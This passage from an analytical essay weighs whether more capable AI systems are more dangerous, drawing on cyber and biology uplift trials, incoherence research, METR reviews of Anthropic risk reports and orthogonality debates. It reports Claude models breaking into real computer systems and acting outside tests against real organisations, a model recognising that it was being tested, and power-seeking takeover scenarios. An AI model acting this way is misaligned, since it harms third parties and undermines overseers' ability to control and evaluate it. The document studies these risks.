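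Damage can also rise faster than capability. In one AISI test, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Opus 4.6 completed 28 steps in the best of its ten attempts but never finished, while Mythos Preview finished in three of ten. If the steps were independent, raising the success rate on each from 90% to 96% would raise the chance of finishing from about 3% to about 27%. A benchmark that scored each step would show only a modest improvement, even though a completed attack had become much more likely. *5 Takes on Mythos* calls this a "dangerous threshold effect".

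AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up at a time when AI models' cyber skills were already improving rapidly. But the simulated networks in the tests had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

It's also unclear how much better the model was at finding vulnerabilities. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, one of the most thoroughly checked pieces of open-source software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

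### Biology

A hacking test can run entirely on computers, but making a biological weapon also takes practical laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this skill. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

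In the main result, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference of about one person. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical one by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly hindered participants or substantially helped them.

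Effects have been larger in written tests. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The average score was 25% for people with only the internet, 42% for those with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for those with the more capable Claude Opus 4. This trial is unusually relevant to the danger assumption because it compared a more capable model with a less capable one, not just AI with no AI.

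The results are compatible because a better model can improve someone's plan without improving their manual skill, and a novice may not know what to ask when an experiment fails. But both trials used models from the first half of 2025, which are now far behind the best ones, so we can't conclude from the laboratory trial that current models give novices little help.

There are hints that the situation has changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as citing "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and possible attempts at misuse that Anthropic had blocked. It's hard to judge this evidence without knowing how the trials were designed or how large the effects were.

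The evidence for the misuse claim is therefore strong for exploits, and weaker for biology, where it comes mostly from plans on paper.

### Do more capable models fail more consistently?

A system with bad goals would be most dangerous if it pursued them reliably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models' failures look like this or are just a mess. They split a model's error into two parts:

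error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, so it captures mistakes the model makes consistently. Variance is how much the results differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose three systems should each pay a bill of $100:

| System | What it pays | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
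|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $110 every time | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| B | $90 or $110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| C | $100 or $120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 50% |

System A behaves as if it had the wrong target. System B has the right target on average but keeps missing it.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair tasks and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question or task.

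Task length had the clearest effect. On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was also true when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter answers to the same question, so the effect did not arise only because harder questions take longer. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

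In an artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the models larger reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts. That works for a quiz, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending money or deleting files.

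Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a bad goal. If they are right, their finding counts against some of the most alarming versions of the bad-goals claim. But capable models could still be dangerous, since accidents get worse as people trust AI with more important work.

Incoherence is also only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a more incoherent model can still be more reliable. Suppose a small model's total error is 80, half of it from variance, and a large model's is 20, three-quarters of it from variance. Incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, but variance falls from 40 to 15.

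The experiments don't test the case that worries safety researchers most, in which training rewards the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks rewarded more or less the right thing. In the other case, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a capable model would learn the wrong behavior thoroughly. Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to faulty training tasks.

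Another problem is that a model can act purposefully within a single attempt even when its behaviour is unpredictable from one attempt to the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

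If those runs count as repeats of a single task, about 79% of the error is variance, because the model stayed within bounds in the other 34. By this measure, the failure was mostly inconsistency. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three similar ones partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which sounds like a model pursuing a goal. The 34 runs that stayed within bounds did not reduce the harm to the people affected.

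### Low risk because of limited capability

Evaluators can't just give a leading model a destructive goal, so they estimate how likely it is to have bad goals and how much harm it could do if it did.

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence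 suggested.

The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the company's own report. It also assumed that a more capable model with bad goals would do more damage, so it didn't independently test the bad-goals claim. But it does show that the reassurance depends on the model not having bad goals. If a model is safe only because it hasn't developed bad goals so far, its developer should still be concerned that it could.

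A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had similarly given the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 as one reason for judging the risk low. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this reason has become weaker. It is also getting harder to check. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritise.

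By November, METR was less comfortable about the automation of AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive access to non-public data for this review.

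Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its argument, that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A safety argument based on limited capability stops holding once models become capable enough, and a sudden change could mean that nobody knows this has happened until afterward.

### Do safety scores rise with capability?

More capable models might do less harm in practice if the same progress made them better behaved. Ren and colleagues examined this possibility in *Safetywashing* (2024), although they mainly criticized researchers who presented ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

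"Safetywashing" computed a general capability score for each of a large set of language models, using the factor that explained most of the variation in their results on ordinary benchmarks. It then checked how closely various safety benchmarks tracked that score. Many tracked it closely, including ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. This isn't very surprising, since a model that knows more will avoid more misconceptions, and one that reads better will understand more moral dilemmas.

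Scores on tests of social bias and jailbreak resistance didn't reliably improve with capability. Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, improved with capability on a measure that also rewarded accuracy, but mostly didn't on a measure of calibration alone.

The WMDP benchmark tests for knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so a safer model gets more of the questions wrong. More capable models got more of them right, as the misuse claim predicts.

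The models in the study are now very old, and later evidence is mixed. Among Kaplan's four Claude models, for example, those with stronger pretraining had better misalignment scores, but the best-behaved one was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. Scores may also depend heavily on chance. Hägele and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected, so a single run of such a test is weak evidence.

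Overall risk can grow even while behaviour improves. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but causes ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is five times as great. This may be roughly what is happening at Anthropic, which raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report.

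The commentary also describes an increase in risk that had little to do with capability. Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

### Harm also needs resources and access

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety researchers are too quick to infer power, the ability to change one's surroundings, from capability. People today are far more powerful than people 10,000 years ago, but mostly because they have better tools and institutions, not better brains. A brilliant AI system with no money, equipment or permissions has little power, so Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on limiting the power AI systems get.

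Others who take the risk more seriously accept much of this. *Set Sail For Fail?* points out that a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle couldn't do anything of interest, however intelligent the system inside it was. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject the idea that more capable AI simply means greater danger. For a system acting on its own, they also consider its autonomy, its access to the outside world, its persistence and the weakness of the safeguards around it. They add that even a civilisation-scale disaster wouldn't necessarily cause extinction, because people live in many places and some could adapt.

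This is a good objection to the claim that more capable systems *will* do more harm, but a weaker one to the other claims, which are about what a system could do in the same circumstances. For example, a better hacker is still more dangerous than a worse one with the same bank account and internet connection.

Capability and access are also linked in practice. People give more access to systems that work well, because an assistant that can't open the accounts or run the software it needs isn't much use. A system good at hacking may be able to get access that nobody meant to give it.

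Access can also come from a mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A less capable model with the same connection might not have broken into anything.

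Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for other cases. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding anything else as severe. Serious incidents of this kind therefore seem to have been very rare. However, the search covered records from tests, training and internal work rather than everything customers do, and it relied on a model to recognise other models' misbehaviour.

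Some evidence of harm also comes from outside tests. *5 Takes on Mythos* notes that the International AI Safety Report discussed AI-assisted cyberattacks largely as a hypothetical risk in 2025, while the 2026 edition described real ones, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups. The attackers presumably already had plenty of money and equipment, so they may well have lacked only capability.

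### Defenders gain too

A model that finds vulnerabilities can help the people who fix them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos Preview, reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year of security testing in under three weeks, as Epoch AI notes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to benefit from AI, partly because earlier automated bug-finding tools have helped defenders more than attackers.

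Whether defenders can prevent an attack depends on whether they fix a flaw before attackers can exploit it. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly discovered flaw and a company needs 20 days to fix it, so the company is safe. If AI makes both sides ten times as fast, the company is still safe, because it needs two days and the attackers need three. But if attackers become fifteen times as fast and the company only twice as fast, the attackers need two days and the company needs ten, so it is exposed for eight days.

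Mythos Preview improved most clearly at developing exploits, which are what attackers need most. A working exploit also helps defenders, because it proves that a vulnerability is real and saves people from investigating false alarms. But someone then has to write, test and install the fix, and many organisations are slow at this. Epoch concludes that if such models became widely available, companies would have to fix vulnerabilities much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

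Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start by releasing Mythos Preview to them. That helps only until attackers get a similar model, and it doesn't help organisations that weren't selected.

Biology is probably less favourable to defenders than computing. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can vaccinate a population that quickly. Even if defenders gain more than attackers in computing, the same may not be true elsewhere.

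Better defences can reduce actual harm without making a system any less capable of causing it. The danger assumption could then still be true but matter much less.

### Systems that are useless or below human level

A system that nobody can put to use could still be dangerous. The blunter of the two forum posts from about 2022 gives the example of a highly intelligent system that pursues a single goal regardless of what its owner asks for. It would have almost no effectiveness, because it wouldn't help with anything the owner wanted. But if its goal were destructive, it could pursue that goal very efficiently.

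This shows that effectiveness can't serve as a measure of danger. An uplift trial would score the system at about zero, since people with it would achieve no more than people without it. Legg and Hutter's formula might also give it a low score because it ignores rewards. To detect the danger, a tester would have to look at what the system does by itself.

The example is less worrying as a forecast. Companies sell systems that do what customers ask, so one that never did would probably not be released. It could still do damage before anyone switched it off, particularly if its developers had given it internet access while investigating why it didn't help. A more realistic case is probably a system that is useful nearly all the time but has a bad goal that matters only in rare situations.

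Systems well below human level can also do great harm. *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, from the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, calls whether Mythos is AGI a red herring because "AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm". *Set Sail For Fail?* likewise argues that a system could compete with people for resources even if it couldn't write poetry or make bagels.

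An AI's lack of an ability is reassuring only if it would need that ability to cause the harm. In 2023, an amateur repeatedly beat one of the strongest Go programs with a simple trick that most human players would have noticed. The same program could beat any professional who didn't know the trick. Someone who assumed that a Go champion must be able to see such an obvious threat would have badly underestimated the program.

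AI systems can make up for weaknesses in similar ways. A system with poor judgement about which vulnerability to look for could run a thousand copies of itself and check everything. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that limited systems can also be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. They add that people can do severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy.

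This is consistent with the danger assumption, because a weak system can be dangerous and a stronger one more dangerous still. It is also a reason to worry before AI reaches human level. General capability is a reasonable guide to how danger changes between generations of general-purpose models, but for any particular harm it's better to test the abilities required to cause it.

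## Does the case for concern fail if its key term is unclear?

People reason with unclear words all the time, usually without harm. Whether the lack of a definition for "highly capable" weakens the case for concern depends on the way in which the phrase is unclear.

### Vagueness and ambiguity

A word is vague if it has no sharp boundary. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, some people would call a 180 cm man tall and others wouldn't. A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts "bald", which is vague, with "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

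Vagueness rarely makes an argument invalid. If all tall people hit their heads on a certain doorway, and Erik is tall, then Erik will hit his head. People may disagree about whether Erik is tall at 180 cm, but that is a dispute about a premise. The conclusion still follows as long as "tall" has the same cutoff in both premises. If "tall" means over 195 cm in the claim about the doorway and over 175 cm in the claim about Erik, both premises can be true even if Erik doesn't hit his head.

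Vagueness also causes trouble in long chains of small steps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap, but anyone who keeps applying this rule will end up calling a single grain a heap. A developer could make the same mistake by approving each new model because it is only slightly more capable than the last, which was safe.

Ambiguity can make an argument fail even when it looks good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: all bachelors are necessarily unmarried, and Adam was a bachelor, so Adam was necessarily unmarried. The first premise is true if it means that nobody can be both married and a bachelor. But the conclusion seems to mean that Adam could never have married, which doesn't follow.

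"Highly capable" is both vague and ambiguous. It is vague because each of its three standards has borderline cases, which is a tolerable problem. The ambiguity is more serious, because a writer can switch from one standard to another without noticing. Even the best-current-models standard can mislead by itself, because it refers to different systems at different dates, much as "I" refers to different people depending on the speaker.

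Sceptics also use unclear terms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that both critics and supporters of the case for concern use words such as "catastrophic" and "existential" without making clear whether they mean the same thing.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the best-known argument for concern of exactly this kind of ambiguity. Swoboda and colleagues mention their paper as one of the few scholarly works to oppose that argument. In Müller and Cannon's version, it goes like this:

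1. People could realistically create superintelligent AI, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. (This is the orthogonality thesis, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.)
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim about losing control requires general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal without questioning the goal. This is close to Legg and Hutter's notion of intelligence.

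Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order. They compare general intelligence to an army general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence is enough for AI to escape human control. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, but a chess program has no information about the world outside the board. To become a threat, it would have to work out that it needs electricity, or that its opponent has weaknesses outside the game. They argue that a system able to reason about such things should also be able to assess whether its goal is worth pursuing.

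They illustrate this with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++, which is superintelligent in the instrumental sense. According to the usual argument, some thoughts are open to it and others aren't. Here are some of them, slightly reworded:

| Open to the program | Not open to the program |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | Winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
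| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. |

Müller and Cannon see no reason why a system that has the thoughts on the left couldn't also have those on the right, and they call the line between the two arbitrary.

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to defend the argument. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so the system has nothing to find out. They reply that human extinction would then be a "risk" only by some people's standards, and that supporters of the argument haven't stated or defended this assumption. The second is to say that the system might see what is right but have no motivation to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is possible, and Müller and Cannon add that the argument would then no longer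 depend on the orthogonality thesis.

Even if they are right about all this, the danger assumption still holds. They concede that "highly capable instrumental AI" could cause significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. They dispute the claim that a superintelligence with a terrible goal would escape human control, which is much stronger than the claim that more capable systems can be more destructive.

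### Would a system that thinks about its goals change them?

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A system that is extremely good at achieving goals in the real world would be hard to control for that reason. Häggström can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, and so treats all intelligence as instrumental.

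He agrees that a superintelligent system could think about its goals, but he denies that it would usually change them. Suppose an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and something leads it to consider protecting ecosystems instead. To compare the two goals, it needs a standard for what makes one better. Its only standard so far is the number of paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its current goal, because pursuing that goal would produce more of them.

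In some cases, though, a system has reason to rewrite its own goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, its captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor comes across. If it agrees, it gets 10¹⁷ paperclips. It agrees, because that leads to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), collects other such cases.

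Miller and colleagues use such cases to separate two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal in every environment. The weak version is that for more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. The kidnapped paperclip maker is a counterexample only to the strong version. The case for concern needs an intermediate claim, that a very intelligent system could keep a harmful goal in the actual world.

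Häggström also finds an ambiguity in Müller and Cannon's example. A thought could be "accessible" to the Go program because the program can consider it, or because the program can come to believe it. A superintelligent program could consider everything in the right-hand column. But greater intelligence makes a program less likely to reach false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" just means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing all humans isn't bad when the number of wins stays the same, and a clever program won't believe that it is.

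If "bad" means something else, such as causing more suffering than pleasure, the program could easily learn that killing everyone is bad, but it would still need a reason to care.

This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it assumes that the system has one clear final goal. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the change. Häggström attributes this to people being confused about what they ultimately want, unlike the paperclip maker. The paperclip maker may have a clear goal, but developers train today's models instead of writing a goal into them, so any goals these models have could be as mixed as a person's. A system with several conflicting goals could use one to criticise another.

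An AI's ability to reflect on its goals wouldn't be much comfort, because people who think hard about their goals sometimes become kinder and sometimes become fanatics. Müller and Cannon need a reason to expect an AI's reflections to lead it to good goals.

Müller and Cannon also need to explain AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale. AIXI isn't limited to one game and, as they mention, it has no way to revise its reward. It therefore seems general enough to be dangerous without being able to question its goal. They could reply that nobody can build AIXI, and that a real system with such wide understanding would have to be able to reason about goals, but they would have to argue for this.

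### Where moral realism leaves the dispute open

The paperclip maker might have a better standard available if some goals really are better than others. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths, which hold whatever anyone wants. Häggström points out that this wouldn't be enough to change the system's behaviour. Two other things would also have to be true:

- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what the moral truths are.
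- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligent paperclip maker would give up its goal of making paperclips, and most of his reply to Müller and Cannon would fail. He is sceptical about it, but admits that part of his reasoning is circular, because it assumes an AI can have a stable final goal of any kind.

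The dispute continues. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is a "decent chance" that AI and people will come to share values. It adds that such an AI would follow the true values whether or not its designers liked them.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks the orthogonality thesis without relying on moral truths. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so evolved intelligence always comes with values, and the paper concludes that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence and values are completely separate in animals, but a weaker reason to expect good values in AI, which developers produce by a different process. Intelligence can also come with values that exclude the welfare of others, as a tiger's values exclude the welfare of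 deer.

Even if the whole Tall Order is true, people may not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's case in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligent system would then have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.

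Nobody knows whether the Tall Order is true, so Häggström treats it as lowering the risk without removing it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. If the Tall Order is 30% likely to be true, the overall risk is 7%.

The Tall Order is about "sufficiently intelligent" agents, but a system could be intelligent enough to do enormous damage well before it could settle a question that philosophers have argued about for thousands of years.

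### What joins demand to danger?

The argument from the demand and danger assumptions may contain the same kind of mistake. If people mainly want effectiveness, meaning systems that add a lot to what they can do, and danger depends mainly on goal-achieving intelligence, the argument becomes:

1. People will build highly effective systems.
2. Systems with high goal-achieving intelligence can do great harm.
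3. So people will build systems that can do great harm.

This argument is invalid because its premises are about different properties. It needs the further premise that at least some of the highly effective systems people build will also have high goal-achieving intelligence. "Some" is enough, provided that line 2 is true of those systems, because even a large majority of harmless systems wouldn't protect the world from a dangerous one.

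People don't have to want intelligence for this premise to be true. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of tables. If people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay as much or more for fire-resistant ones.

One reason to accept the extra premise is that effectiveness and intelligence tend to rise together. Many tasks people want done, such as running a business or designing an experiment, involve choosing actions by predicting their results. A system that does this well for its user is probably also good at achieving goals in general. Carlsmith adds that even when a task doesn't need this ability, the most efficient way to automate many tasks may be to train one general system and adapt it to each.

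But effectiveness can also rise without a rise in intelligence. A better interface helps users without making the model more intelligent, and a specialised tool can be extremely useful while being unable to do anything else. Carlsmith also warns that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 had very little of the broad understanding of the world that someone might have expected them to need.

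Companies could also combine limited systems. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an automated chief executive consists of separate systems that propose plans, predict their effect on earnings, predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and divide them into tasks. Together, these systems pursue the goal of running the company, though none does so alone. Dividing the work this way makes the parts easier for people to supervise, but it doesn't show that the whole is any less dangerous.

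The case for concern only needs effectiveness and intelligence to rise together often enough that developers who keep making more effective systems will eventually make some that are also very intelligent. The correlations between benchmark scores, and the general-purpose models that companies now sell, make this likely.

Another possible link is that developers can't tell the two properties apart before they build a system. They might want only a useful assistant and find out afterwards that training has also produced an ability to plan. Carlsmith thinks this could happen unexpectedly, and that developers might not be able to tell that it had.

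This shows how a developer could build a dangerous system by accident, but not how likely that is. If only one useful system in a million had the dangerous kind of intelligence, developers' ignorance would hardly matter. The link therefore depends on the claim that useful systems often have that kind of intelligence. Developers can also test a system after building it and withhold it if the tests reveal that it is dangerous.

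Competition provides a different kind of link because it can reward partial control. Carlsmith accepts that people won't knowingly use a system that is obviously out of control. If developers couldn't stop cleaning robots from killing cats, the robot industry would probably be unprofitable and few cats would die. He is more worried about systems that behave well in tests and in most ordinary use but would seek power in some untested situation.

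He compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. The chimps would design vaccines and win elections for whoever gave them enough food and entertainment, but they don't care about people and would take power if that got them more food. Even if everyone knew this, people would find it hard to refuse the chimps' help during a pandemic, or when a rival was already using it.

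Developers also don't pay for all the harm they risk. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion but have a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so society would be better off without the release. But if the company could never lose more than $20 billion, its own expected loss is only $200 million. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, make the related point that a developer that stops doesn't remove the risk, because its rivals will carry on.

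Competition doesn't always have this effect. Carlsmith notes that drug companies compete fiercely without abandoning safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability stop them. Safety failures can also be expensive, as when the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders. Reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are holding back their strongest models suggest that a company can resist competitive pressure, at least for a while.

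Competition explains why someone might use a system that is only partly under control, which supports the step from "can do great harm" to "will do great harm". But it gives no reason to think that an effective system would be intelligent, so it can't replace the claim that effectiveness and intelligence rise together.

### Replacing the phrase with a specific property

Some defenders of the case for concern avoid the problem by using a specific property in every premise instead of an undefined phrase.

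Carlsmith does this most carefully. His argument is about systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
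- **Strategic awareness:** the model it uses for planning is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or kept power over people.

AlphaGo plans, but it isn't strategically aware, because it models only the game of Go. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if someone tried to turn it off, and would use that prediction in its plans.

Carlsmith then argues separately that such systems will be possible and affordable, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that it will be much harder to make them safe than to make them attractive to use. After that, he considers whether they would seek power and whether people could stop them. In 2021 he put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and the following year he raised it to over 10%.

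This makes testing easier. A tester can check whether a system outperforms experts at hacking, and whether it can predict the effects of being shut down. It's harder to check whether the system uses those predictions when it plans. The phrase "some set of tasks" is also imprecise, and the tasks that bring power can change as society does. Carlsmith admits this and doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He deliberately chose a threshold that includes some systems that may not be very threatening.

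The drawback is that demand becomes harder to establish. Showing that people want useful AI is no longer enough, because they must either want AI that plans and understands power or be unable to get what they want without it. Carlsmith says it would be a substantial source of comfort if such systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

His definition also leaves out most misuse. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to extinction, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI with goals of its own, and point out that they assume different capabilities. A model could help terrorists make a pathogen without planning anything, so no single property is likely to define "highly capable" for both routes.

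Another proposal, from online discussions among safety researchers, grades AI systems by how much they speed up AI research. A "3x" system is as useful to an AI company as having all its employees work three times as fast as they could with the AI of January 2023. Under this definition, the company can spend as much on running the AI as on salaries.

If AI makes researchers three times as fast, AI progress speeds up by less than that, because researchers also have to wait for computers. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which six are people's work and four are waiting. If the people become three times as fast, their part takes two weeks and the whole project takes six, so the project is only about 1.7 times as fast.

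Researchers could measure the speed-up with uplift trials, so this definition is more testable than Carlsmith's. It also makes demand easy to show, because AI companies want faster research. But it works poorly for tasks that people would never do by hand. Developers already use models to produce training data and grade other models' answers. If they couldn't train current models any other way, even a fairly weak older model might count as providing an enormous speed-up. Counting only the work that employees would otherwise do avoids this problem, but could give a low score to a system whose mass-produced training tasks transformed the field.

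The definition also assumes that AI research is the main route to danger, either because faster research soon leads to much more powerful systems or because a system that is good at AI research will be good at other research too. Neither reason is true by definition, and a program that could only design viruses might be dangerous without speeding up AI research at all.

The boldest reply leaves the right property unidentified. When a critic objects that intelligence doesn't bring power over the world, some defenders ask the critic to consider whatever mental property does, and how likely AI is to one day have far more of it than people do.

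Cappelen and colleagues do something similar when they define "extremely powerful" AI as AI with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. They then ask whether such systems will exist and, if so, whether they would destroy humanity. Humanity could survive because the science is too hard, because governments ban the research, because the systems don't want to destroy humanity, or because people can detect and disable the ones that do.

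Disputes about the word "intelligence" matter much less when a threat can be understood without a scale of intelligence. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the objection that intelligence may not be a single quantity, so "superintelligence" might not even make sense. They answer that millions of roughly human-level systems in control of the economy and of weapons could also threaten humanity.

But these systems can do great harm by definition, so the definition can't be evidence for the danger assumption. It also gives testers nothing to measure, because they can't identify the property without already knowing what would let a system dominate the world. And there may be no such mental property. If power comes mostly from money, institutions and weapons, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, no amount of mental ability would be enough without them.

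Defenders of this reply also still have to explain why people trying to build something useful would end up building AI that can dominate the world, since hardly anyone wants to buy that ability.
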